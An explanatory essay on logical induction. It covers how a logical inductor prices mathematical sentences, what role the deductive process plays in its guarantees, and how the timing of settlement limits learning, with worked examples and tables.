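# The deductive process in logical induction, and what could settle empirical claims in its place

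## How a logical inductor works and where the deductive process enters

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined a standard for such a reasoner, gave an algorithm that meets it and proved many consequences. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it serves as an ideal for comparison, much as Solomonoff induction (an uncomputable recipe for predicting any computable sequence of observations) does for learning from data. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one situation where the ideal applies, in which a program that can read another program's source code may need to estimate how likely the other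 is to cooperate before it has found a proof either way.

Can a reasoner reach the truth just by making its beliefs agree with one another, without labels (right answers supplied from outside)? The question matters wherever nobody can check the answer. Arbital's *Learning and logic*, an essay on training machines to reason about logical statements, gives the mass of the Higgs boson as an example of a fact we might want a learner to discover without any external test of success. Logical induction can seem to show that this is possible, because a logical inductor often becomes confident of theorems long before their proofs arrive, and many of the arguments about it rely on bettors who profit when its probabilities fail to fit together. Whether it does show this depends on how one component, the deductive process, affects the bets.

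Logical induction deals with logical uncertainty, as opposed to the more familiar empirical kind. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, our uncertainty is empirical, and someone has to look to find out how the coin landed. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, our uncertainty is logical, because we already have all the information and lack only the time to work out the answer.

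Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about the digit. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is (a truth of arithmetic follows from anything), so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains this in terms of coherence, the agreement of probabilities with one another under the laws of logic and probability. A fully coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic gives probability 1 to every theorem. No computer program can be fully coherent, and it is much less obvious what a program can gain from partial coherence.

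### Sentences, prices and traders

A *sentence* is a formula in some formal language, such as "1+1=2" or "this program outputs 0 on input 7". The only logic built into the framework is Boolean logic, which uses *and*, *or*, *not* and *implies*. A richer theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers), is added as a collection of formulas whose smallest parts are equations and quantified statements. Boolean logic ignores the internal structure of these parts, so it establishes that "1+1=2" and "not (1+1=2)" have opposite truth values but not which of them is true.

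On each day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a *price* Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A *share* in φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares at the listed price. A price of 75 cents therefore represents 75% confidence that φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call the computable sequence of daily price lists a *market*.

A *trader* is a strategy that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day. The size of an order can depend on every price up to and including that day's, but it must vary continuously with those prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make the order jump. Buying s shares of φ on day n brings a gain of s × (W(φ) − Pₙ(φ)), where W(φ) is 1 if φ turns out true and 0 otherwise. Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. The theory considers only efficient traders, whose computing time on day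 n is bounded by a polynomial in n.

A trader can profit without any information about the subject of the sentences it trades. One trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. The two sentences have the same truth value by Boolean logic alone, so the trader keeps the price difference whatever φ means. Traders like this one make the theory look like a theory of pure consistency.

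### The deductive process and the worlds it leaves open

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before:

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

Dₙ contains everything the process has declared true by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The paper also describes the process as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a curated database. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes the sets as growing stocks of "trusted statements". Any computable list that only grows qualifies, whether or not its statements are proved or true, so the trust comes from whoever picks the process.

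The list affects the bets through *worlds*. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if the assignment obeys Boolean logic; for example, "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. A *plausible world* on day n is a propositionally consistent world in which every sentence in Dₙ is true.

Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, there is a plausible world in which 1+1=2 is false until the deductive process produces something that rules it out. The definition deliberately allows this because a limited reasoner can check by computation whether finitely many truth values fit Dₙ under Boolean logic, but has no general way to check whether they fit everything that the axioms imply. As Dₙ grows, the set of plausible worlds shrinks. A sentence is *settled* when all the remaining plausible worlds agree about it. The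 sentence doesn't need to appear in Dₙ. For example, ψ is settled if Dₙ contains "φ or ψ" and "not φ".

### Exploitation and the criterion

To judge a trader, add up all its trades through day n and value the total in every world plausible on that day. Then collect these values over all days:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ stands for the trader's orders on day i, including the cash it paid or received. The trader *exploits* the market if this set of numbers is bounded below but not above, which means its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

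In the paper's example, a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the theorem first appears in the deductive process on day 100.

| Day | Paid so far (dollars) | Net value in the worst plausible world | Net value in the best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 49.50 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |
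| 1,000 | 500.00 | +500.00 | +500.00 |

Through day 99, the trader's shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so its possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. On day 100, those worlds stop being plausible. Every share the trader holds is now worth a dollar in all the remaining worlds, and each new purchase earns a guaranteed 50 cents. The possible loss never exceeded $49.50 and the gain has no limit, so the trader exploits the market.

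If the list never included the theorem or anything that implies it, the prices and trades would stay the same, and 1+1 would still be 2. But the worst plausible value would keep falling without limit, reaching −500 dollars on day 1,000, so this trader would not exploit the market. Pricing "1+1=2" at 10 cents and its negation at 90 would not create an arbitrage between the two either, because the prices add up to a dollar. Those prices are consistent with each other but strongly favor the false sentence, and listing the theorem is what turns that mistake into a loss for the market.

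That entry need not be the sentence the trader bet on. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars together and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even though neither sentence ever pays out. The profit comes from an inconsistency between the two prices, but they are inconsistent only given "φ or ψ", which came from the deductive process.

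A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it relative to that process. A *logical inductor* is a market that satisfies this criterion.

The criterion loosens an older test of rationality. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a reasoner but together guarantee a loss, and the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability by requiring that no such set exist. Limited reasoners cannot meet this standard, because a bookmaker can build a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the reasoner has missed. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the requirement in two ways. They consider only traders who compute their strategies efficiently, and they allow the reasoner to lose money to these traders as long as none with limited risk can make unlimited profits, which means a logical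 inductor can be badly wrong for a long time.

The logical induction criterion is always defined relative to a deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for *any* deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. Which sentences that market comes to believe depends on the process. To get beliefs about a particular theory, one picks a process that is *complete* for it, meaning that in the long run the process eliminates all the worlds that contradict the theory and no others. For example, listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic in order of proof length is a complete process for Peano arithmetic. A complete process still leaves open any independent sentence, one that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

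### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm keeps a pool of simulated traders and looks for prices that the pool cannot beat. Each day it adds one trader from a list that includes every efficient trader, and it runs many copies of each, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It combines their orders into those of a single "trading firm", giving exponentially smaller weights to later traders and larger budgets. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the firm's combined order for day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the firm's orders change continuously with prices. If the firm would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, then at some price in between it does neither, and if it would still buy at 1 dollar or sell at 0, it cannot gain from the trade. (Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning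 to many sentences at once.) Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, the firm never gains more than a dollar in total. But the firm holds a fixed fraction of every trader's orders, and the budgets limit what the other traders can lose for it, so if any trader could exploit the prices, the firm's gains would be unlimited. Because the firm's gains are limited, no trader can exploit the prices.

The deductive process enters through the budgets, one step before the search for prices. Dₙ determines which worlds are plausible, and the algorithm permanently shuts down a copy of a trader once its losses in any one of them reach its whole budget. The search for prices doesn't use the deductive process, because the limit of 2⁻ⁿ dollars applies in every world, plausible or not.

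Suppose the trader who buys "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day faces an opponent who sells a share every day at the same price. Each could lose 50 cents a day, so until the sentence is settled, the copies on both sides run out of money at the same pace, those with 10 dollars after 20 days and those with 20 dollars after 40. When the deductive process outputs the theorem on day 100, it rules out the worlds in which the buyer loses. Buyers who started with 50 dollars or more are still trading, and nothing can shut them down after that, while sellers with larger and larger budgets keep dropping out. The firm's combined order therefore shifts further towards buying, and only prices close to 1 dollar keep that order from bringing a sizeable gain. The deductive process influences prices only by determining which traders still have money. The example also suggests why timing matters, since buyers who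 started with less than 50 dollars were right but ran out of money before the theorem appeared.

### What kind of supervisor this is

In machine learning, supervision means training against correct answers that come from outside the learner. The deductive process is a supervisor in a slightly wider sense, because it is a signal from outside the beliefs that determines who wins the bets. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic and connects the algorithm to a theorem prover, the algorithm receives only a stream of items such as "number 8517 is false" or "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". From these it forms accurate beliefs about arithmetic. If it is connected to a prover for set theory instead, the same algorithm forms beliefs about sets. What it knows about its subject depends on that stream, so logical induction is not an example of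 a reasoner that finds the truth from consistency alone.

Still, this supervisor differs from a person who labels photographs. The labeller must judge what each picture shows, which the learner could not have computed, and may get it wrong. Theorems follow from axioms by computation alone, so once someone has chosen the axioms and the rules of proof, a machine can generate every label without further human judgement. If "no labels" means no human answers to individual questions, a logical inductor for arithmetic does work without labels.

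Arbital sketches a training scheme that uses both sources of correction. One program assigns probabilities to sentences, and a second is rewarded for finding inconsistencies in those probabilities. The second program can also point to an observed fact that the first has not assigned probability 1. If it uses only observed facts, the scheme reduces to ordinary supervised learning. If it uses the consistency checks instead, it can go through a computation step by step and, without any observations, force the first program to be right about the result.

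This differs from the case of "1+1=2" at 10 cents, where consistent prices stayed wrong, because Arbital's checks go beyond Boolean logic. One of them requires that a general statement imply each of its instances, which is a rule of proof. A challenger who applies such rules in the right order is carrying out a deduction, and so does the work of the deductive process. The order matters because some inconsistency always remains to be found, and the first program ends up consistent only on the kinds of question that the challenger tends to ask. Arbital describes the lack of any principled way to make those questions relevant as the scheme's most important deficiency.

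In both designs, the correction comes from a computation that someone carries out under fixed rules. Such a computation exists for the digit of π, however long it takes, but not for the coin that fell out of sight.

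## Which guarantees need settlement and which do not

A logical inductor's guarantees need not all depend on the deductive process, even though the process is part of the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their central theorems by supposing that the prices lack some good property and then describing an efficient trader who would exploit the lack, with limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains. We can tell whether a theorem needs settlement by looking at where the trader's profit comes from. Sometimes the profit exists in every world from the start, and sometimes it appears only after the deductive process has ruled some worlds out.

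### Convergence and resale

The convergence theorem states that for every sentence φ the daily prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), … approach a single number, the limiting price P∞(φ).

Suppose the price of φ did not converge. Then for some level p and some margin ε, it would fall below p − ε and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. With p at 50 cents and ε at 10 cents, each round trip earns at least 20 cents. After a hundred round trips the trader has at least 20 dollars in cash and no shares, so its profit does not depend on whether φ is true.

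The full proof has to deal with two complications. Orders must vary continuously with prices, so the trader buys a growing fraction of a share as the price drops from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and sells in the same gradual way on the other side. It must also limit its risk. A trader who bought and resold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit on every batch, but its possible loss would grow with each one, and it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. Its cash on day n is at least

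−p + (ε/2) × (number of shares traded so far),

and the number of shares traded grows without limit. Whatever fraction of a share it still holds is worth at least zero, so its total value grows without limit in *every* world, plausible or not.

This argument does not use Dₙ. The same trader would exploit an oscillating market relative to any list that is consistent with at least one world, including an empty list or a list of falsehoods. Beliefs therefore converge even if no sentence is ever settled, but they need not converge to anything true. A theorem that never reaches the list can stay at 10 cents forever.

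Resale also gives a result about timing called preemptive learning. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, and the price of each φₙ reaches at least p on day n or later. Then for large n, the price on day n is already close to p or above it. Otherwise, a trader could buy φₙ on day n at the lower price and sell it back when the price rose. After the sale, the trader's profit is the difference between the two prices, which is the same in every world.

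This trader's debt can keep growing, though, even if every purchase ends in profit. Suppose it spends a dollar a day, and a purchase made on day n sells for 2 dollars on day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent 1,000 dollars and recovered about 500. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a lemma about repeated investments. One trader runs a series of investments, each of which will eventually gain at least a fixed fraction ε of its size in every world consistent with the theory. The trader keeps the total size of its open investments at or below one share. It closes an investment and reuses the money when all but a fraction ε/3 of the investment's trading is over and its holdings are worth at least 2ε/3 of its size in every plausible world. From then on, the investment can't be worth less than ε/3 of its size. If the available investments did not shrink towards nothing, the gains would add up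 without limit.

This lemma uses the deductive process to test whether an investment can be closed. An investment passes without the process if the trader has resold everything it bought, because its value then doesn't depend on which world is the true one. If the trader still holds shares, the investment passes only once the process has ruled out the worlds in which those shares are worth too little. The lemma supports both theorems that need settlement and theorems that don't, and the difference between them is whether their investments need the process to pass this test.

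### Limit coherence

Limiting prices also form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the background theory, for example Peano arithmetic, according to the limit coherence theorem. A 1964 result of the logician Haim Gaifman shows that three conditions are enough to establish this. Every theorem must have limiting price 1, and every sentence that the theory refutes must have limiting price 0. And if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" must equal the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ.

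Suppose φ is a theorem but its limiting price is less than 1 − ε. Since prices converge and the process eventually settles φ, there is a day s from which φ is settled and its price stays below 1 − ε. A trader who buys one share a day starting on day s pays less than 1 − ε for each share, which is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so by day n the trader is ahead by at least ε × (n − s). Without settlement, the same purchases would add to the trader's possible loss every day.

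The number s is a constant in the program of the trader in this proof, so the trader doesn't search for a proof of φ or consult the list. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including the one that happens to contain the right constant. The process therefore only has to change what the trader's shares are worth, and doesn't have to give the trader any information.

The condition on sums works in a similar way, but what the process has to settle is a relation. Suppose the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and the prices converge to 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". Each day a trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" and sells a share each of φ and ψ, which leaves it 10 cents in hand. The rest depends on the world:

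| World | Trader collects | Trader pays | Result including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Exactly one is true | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Both are true | 1 | 2 | −0.90 |

Boolean logic allows the world in the last row. Until the deductive process rules that world out, the trader's possible loss grows by 90 cents a day. Afterwards, each day's 10 cents is certain, even if the process never settles φ or ψ.

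In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this proof to the standard Dutch book arguments for coherent beliefs. The trades are the same, but this trader has to wait for the deductive process to supply the logical relations between the bets, which a Dutch book takes as given.

### Theorems that come in a sequence

The result that most resembles insight without feedback is provability induction. Imagine a slow program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove this in general. For any particular n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" does have a proof, because one can run the program on n and look. The sentences are quick to write down but may be very slow to prove, taking say 1 day for the first, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. Provability induction states that for any such quickly written sequence of theorems,

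Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For large n, the price of the nth sentence is close to a dollar by day n, however far off its proof may be.

In the proof sketch, a trader waits for a day a on which φₐ costs less than 1 − ε, buys one share, holds it until it is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and then starts again. It never risks more than a dollar and gains at least ε each time. If the price of the day's sentence fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader's gains would grow without limit. In the full proof, the trader runs a quick check, which can lag behind the deductive process, to find out which of its past sentences the process has settled, and it never holds more than one unsettled share.

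All of this depends on the holding period ending. If the process never settled φₐ, the trader would hold its one share forever and never bet again.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the prices to the beliefs of his colleague G. H. Hardy. Hardy checks the conjectures slowly and comes to trust the later ones before he can check them. Here too, the trust rests on the conjectures he has verified.

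The theorem also follows from preemptive learning. Every φₙ is a theorem, so by limit coherence its limiting price is $1. Its price must therefore come close to $1 at some time, and by preemptive learning it is already close on day n. Traders in this version don't need to wait for a payout, since they can resell their shares to the market. But the resale price is high only because the deductive process eventually settles the sentence. Settlement determines each price's limit, and traders competing to buy early bring the price near that limit before the proof appears.

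Most interesting sequences mix true sentences with false ones. *Recurring unbiasedness* covers these, provided each sentence is decidable, meaning that the theory either proves or refutes it. Give each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, by any efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices so far, and let the weights add up to infinity. Write Thm(φᵢ) for 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. The weighted average error up to day n is

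Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Thm(φᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums running from i = 1 to n.

By the theorem, this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. For example, the weights can pick out the sentences priced at about 80 cents. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

The statement of this theorem depends on the deductive process, because Thm(φᵢ) is the verdict that the process will eventually deliver. The proof also depends on it, through the lemma about repeated investments. If the average error stayed away from 0, it would eventually stay on one side, say with prices too low by ε on average. A trader could then buy a long run of the sentences and treat the run as a single investment. The trader can't tell which shares will pay, but a long enough run contains enough true sentences to make a profit overall.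 The investment passes the test for closing once the process has settled enough of the run. Under a related theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, the average error itself goes to zero if verdicts arrive between one prediction and the next.

### Profits on sentences that never pay out

A trader can be sure of a profit even if the deductive process never settles the sentences it bought, although the guarantees so far seem to depend almost entirely on settlement. In the earlier example, a trader bought shares of two sentences, here called A and B, at 20 and 30 cents. It was sure of a profit once the process listed "A or B", even though the process never settled A or B itself.

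Because one sentence is settled, this bet forces the limiting prices of the two unsettled ones to add up to at least a dollar, but it doesn't affect how that total is divided between them. Prices of 99 cents for A and 1 cent for B would satisfy the constraint, and so would the reverse.

*Affine coherence* extends this to any portfolio, that is, any combination of cash and shares bought or sold. Let A₁, A₂, … be a sequence of portfolios of limited size that an efficient program can write down, possibly adjusting them continuously to the prices. Then

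lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ).

"Consistent" means consistent with the background theory, and the lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level it keeps returning to or approaching. So if each portfolio is worth at least b in every consistent world, the price of the nth portfolio on day n cannot keep falling noticeably below b. A symmetric statement covers upper limits.

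Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of seven sequences of sentences in which, at each step, exactly three of the seven sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices learn on time to add up to about 3 dollars, an average of 43 cents each. If the deductive process then refutes one of the seven, that sentence's price goes to zero and the other six have to average 50 cents. If it proves one instead, the other six have to average 33 cents. Settling one sentence therefore changes the prices of six that the process has not settled, and this may in turn change the prices of other sentences related to those six.

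A reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still lack this ability. It could price both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" at a dollar and correct itself only after it finished running the program. Affine coherence means that a reasoner can't keep making such mistakes indefinitely.

In the formula for affine coherence, only the inequality on the left needs settlement. It follows from limit coherence, since the limiting prices average over the consistent worlds, and it requires the deductive process to eliminate the other worlds. The inequality on the right follows from preemptive learning, which uses only resale. Provability induction is a special case of affine coherence, and its second proof divides in the same way.

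Coherence also allows very simple traders, like the one that trades φ against "not not φ". Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons their framework works. Each trader contributes one small piece of logical knowledge, and the market combines the pieces into prices that satisfy many relations at once, though no trader tracks more than a few.

### What an empty list leaves standing

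A process that outputs nothing on any day still counts as a deductive process, so there is a market that meets the criterion relative to it. The market's guarantees are those of the general theorems, with an empty theory in place of Peano arithmetic:

| Theorem | Use of settlement | What remains with an empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | None, because the trader resells its shares | All of it |
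| Preemptive learning | None, for the same reason | All of it |
| Limit coherence | Rules out worlds that contradict the theory, so that theorems go to 1 and the probabilities of exclusive sentences add | Limiting prices obey Boolean logic |
| Provability induction | Ends each holding period and fixes the limiting price at 1 | Holds for quickly written tautologies (sentences true in every Boolean world) |
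| Recurring unbiasedness | Supplies the verdicts that prices are compared with and frees the trader's money | Holds for sentences that Boolean logic alone proves or refutes |
| Affine coherence | Rules out worlds that violate the relation | Holds for relations that follow from Boolean logic |

In such a market, worlds where "1+1=2" is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible forever. The sentence's price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1 (by a theorem called non-dogmatism), and the price of its negation converges to 1 minus that number.

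The limiting price has nothing to do with arithmetic. If we take any market that meets the criterion with an empty list and swap every basic sentence with its negation throughout, each Boolean world becomes another Boolean world and each efficient trader becomes another efficient trader, so the new market also meets the criterion. If the limiting price of "1+1=2" was 90 cents in the old market, it is 10 cents in the new one. No efficient trader can exploit either market, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer the one that gives the true sentence a higher price.

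Boolean relations can still be hard to check, and they can encode a great deal of mathematics. Checking every case of a formula with 100 basic sentences would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, yet the market comes to price quickly written tautologies close to a dollar on time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the laws for reasoning about "all" and "some" as extra axioms of the theory, so the only rule of proof left is to infer ψ from φ and "φ implies ψ". Because this rule is valid in every Boolean world, if a theorem follows from certain axioms, the sentence "if these axioms hold, then so does the theorem" is a tautology, and its price goes to a dollar even if nothing is ever listed. A market with an empty list therefore comes to price every theorem of arithmetic, in this conditional form, close to a dollar, but nothing makes it price the axioms themselves that high.

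One can supply the axioms afterwards, by conditioning on them. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added, and that the same holds for conditioning on a growing list of sentences. Starting from an empty theory and conditioning on more and more axioms of Peano arithmetic therefore gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. The result depends on which axioms a person picks. Someone who conditions on "not (1+1=2)" instead also gets a logical inductor, but for a theory with that sentence as an axiom, and it becomes certain of the falsehood.

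### How much of the credit belongs to the deductive process

A logical inductor's final values arrive at the truth only because a deductive process settles its sentences. Items such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" are the only information about arithmetic that the algorithm receives, and they distinguish a market from its mirror image. Even this item does so, although it settles neither sentence, because its mirror image is the different statement that at least one of the two is false. For anything beyond Boolean logic, more traders or better ones could not make up for the absence of such items, since the mirror-image argument applies to all efficient traders at once.

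Settlement does not explain everything a logical inductor does well. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can easily be right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0, searching through all proofs, and raising a sentence to 1 when its proof turns up. This reasoner can use the same list of proved sentences as a logical inductor, and it ends up certain of the same theorems. But until a theorem's proof appears, the reasoner gives it probability 0, the same as a contradiction. A logical inductor's early confidence in theorems comes from traders who look for patterns and inconsistencies in its prices.

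A sentence can also get a well-founded probability without being settled itself, through its relations to other sentences, as the six remaining sentences did when the process refuted the seventh. Outside Boolean logic, those relations have to come from the list. Arbital's question about the mass of the Higgs boson shows the limits of a list that contains only mathematics. A market with such a list could make its prices for the possible ranges of the mass add up to a dollar, but the list would give it no basis for putting the dollar on the range that physicists measured.

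## How soon and how often claims must be settled

Provability induction means that a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to the theorems in a sequence even though the deductive process, its only source of information about arithmetic, may not reach them for another million days. The inductor can do this because the deductive process has already settled earlier theorems in the sequence, and traders who bet on the pattern profited.

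There can be very few of those earlier settlements. If the proofs arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, the process has settled only seven sentences by day 1,000,000, when the market is pricing the millionth. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the market can be even further ahead of the process. The sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form a sequence of theorems that can be written down quickly, so the inductor eventually assigns high probability to the n²th sentence by day n.

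But the theorem holds only for large enough n and gives no bound on how large n must be, so seven settlements, or even seventy, may be far too few. A long proof need not delay the inductor's belief in the theorem it proves, but it can delay belief in the whole pattern, because the traders who could correct the prices have their money tied up until the proof arrives.

### Feedback between one forecast and the next

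Timing also affects whether the inductor's average error goes to zero. Recurring unbiasedness holds regardless of timing, but it guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence they call *clusters* to show how bad the error can be in between. Each sentence in it states that a particular digit of π is even. The first sentence is about one digit, the next 10 are all about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, and so on. The positions of the digits come from the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no physical computer could come close to computing the fourth of these digits.

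A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. With made-up outcomes, its record would look like this:

| Cluster | Sentences | Outcome | Share true so far | Average error of a 50% price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | 100% | −50 points |
| 2 | 2 to 11 | False | 9% | +41 points |
| 3 | 12 to 111 | True | 91% | −41 points |
| 4 | 112 to 1,111 | True | 99% | −49 points |
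| 5 | 1,112 to 11,111 | False | 10% | +40 points |

Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so the latest digit dominates the average. The price is right throughout, but the record looks badly biased at the end of every cluster. The reasoner has to make thousands of forecasts about a digit before it learns anything about that digit, so it can't correct its forecasts along the way.

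Garrabrant and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by counting only forecasts that are far enough apart. They define a *deferral function* as a function f that assigns to each day n a later day f(n) and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). The bound on computing time allows an efficient trader to recognize the day f(n) when it comes. For example, f(n) could be n + 10, 2n or 2ⁿ.

The theorem, *unbiasedness from feedback*, concerns a weighted average of errors like the one in recurring unbiasedness. Suppose that f is increasing and that only the days f(1), f(2), f(3), … have any weight. Suppose also that an efficient program can work out by day f(n + 1), when the next forecast is due, whether the sentence forecast on day f(n) is true. Then the average error converges to zero.

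The trader in the proof buys the sentence on day f(i) if the market has been underpricing such sentences, and sells it on day f(i + 1). By then the sentence's truth value is easy to compute, so by provability induction the market prices it close to 0 or 1. The trader always bets the same small fraction ε of its wealth, so it can't lose more than the dollar it started with, and its gains multiply. Suppose the prices are 15 cents too low on average and ε is 5%. After 2,000 bets, the proof guarantees that the trader's wealth has grown at least about 148-fold, apart from a constant factor for the early days when the resale prices were still unreliable. If the bias persisted, the trader's wealth would grow without limit, so the bias cannot persist.

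For sequences like *clusters*, Garrabrant and colleagues also use a less strict way of spacing forecasts. A weighting w is *patient* with respect to f if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

wₙ + wₙ₊₁ + … + w_f(n) ≤ C.

Take f(n) = 10n. A weighting that gives every day a weight of 1 is not patient, because the days from n to 10n have a total weight of 9n + 1. A weighting that gives day i a weight of 1/i is patient, because the same days have a total weight below 3. Every cluster lies between some day n and day 10n, so a patient weighting gives each cluster only a limited weight. Since the total weight over all days is infinite, no single digit can dominate the average for long.

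If the fraction of true sentences converges to some p under every patient weighting that an efficient trader could produce, the inductor's price for the nth sentence converges to p. So if the digits are hard to predict, the inductor learns to price the *clusters* sentences at 50 cents. The trader that enforces this counts each share as outstanding until the deductive process has settled the sentence and the deferral date has passed. It never has more than one share outstanding.

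The same problem affects any method that picks forecasters by their total score. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied a learner that is given the results of small computations and must predict the results of those too large to run. They replaced the digits of π with fair coin flips, so that 50% is provably the best forecast. They scored each forecast by its squared error and measured *regret*, a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rival in hindsight.

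Suppose the fifth coin, which accounts for 10,000 of the first 11,111 forecasts, comes up heads. The best possible forecaster, who always says 50%, has a total loss of about 2,778, while a gambler who always says heads has lost at most 1,111. The forecaster is behind by at least 15% of the number of forecasts, and the next coin may put a gambler who always says tails ahead instead. With both gamblers among the rivals, no forecaster's average regret can go to zero.

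Giving later forecasts less weight solves the problem for this sequence, but not for one whose clusters grow even faster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore compare two forecasters only on a series of forecasts in which each was made after the answer to the previous one arrived. Their method converges to the best forecasts whenever one of the forecasters it consults makes them. But it ignores most of the data, and the bounds on how long it takes to converge are very weak.

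### What a delay costs a trader

The one-share trader from the proof of provability induction shows how delay slows learning. Suppose the market prices every theorem in a sequence at 90 cents, and the trader buys each new share on the day the deductive process settles the theorem behind its previous one. The trader then earns 10 cents per share.

| The process settles the sentence from day n | Days on which the trader buys | Rounds completed by day 1,000 | Profit by day 1,000 | End of the tenth round |
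|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days later | 1, 11, 21, 31, … | 99 | $9.90 | Day 101 |
| On day 2n | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 9 | $0.90 | Day 1,024 |
| On day 2ⁿ | 1, 2, 4, 16, … | 3 | $0.30 | A tower of ten 2s |

In the last row, the fourth round ends on day 65,536, and the fifth ends on a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. The trader still exploits the market in all three cases, because it completes infinitely many rounds and never risks more than a dollar. A guarantee about the limit therefore applies equally to a delay of ten days and to one far too long for anyone to wait.

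Reinvesting the profits makes the difference larger. Since every sentence here is a theorem, the trader could safely put all its money into each purchase and multiply it by 1/0.9 each round. By day 1,000, its money would have grown by a factor of about 34,000 with the ten-day delay, 2.6 with the doubling delay and 1.4 with the exponential delay.

For Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, we can also calculate a limit on how often the market makes such a mistake. The trading firm places a fraction 2^−(k+b) of each order made by the copy of the kth trader that has a budget of b dollars. The firm never gains more than a dollar, and the other copies together can't cost it more than 2 dollars, so this copy can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If our one-share trader is number 18 on the list, its copy with a 2-dollar budget can gain at most about 3.1 million dollars. At a gain of 10 cents a round,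 the market can repeat its mistake in at most about 31 million rounds.

This limit is a worst case and may be far above the real number of mistakes. It is measured in completed rounds rather than days, so the time it represents depends on the delay. With a ten-day delay, 31 million rounds take more than 800,000 years. The limit also doesn't specify when the mistakes occur, so a long run of good prices doesn't prove that there will be no more mistakes.

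### Why nobody can compute a deadline

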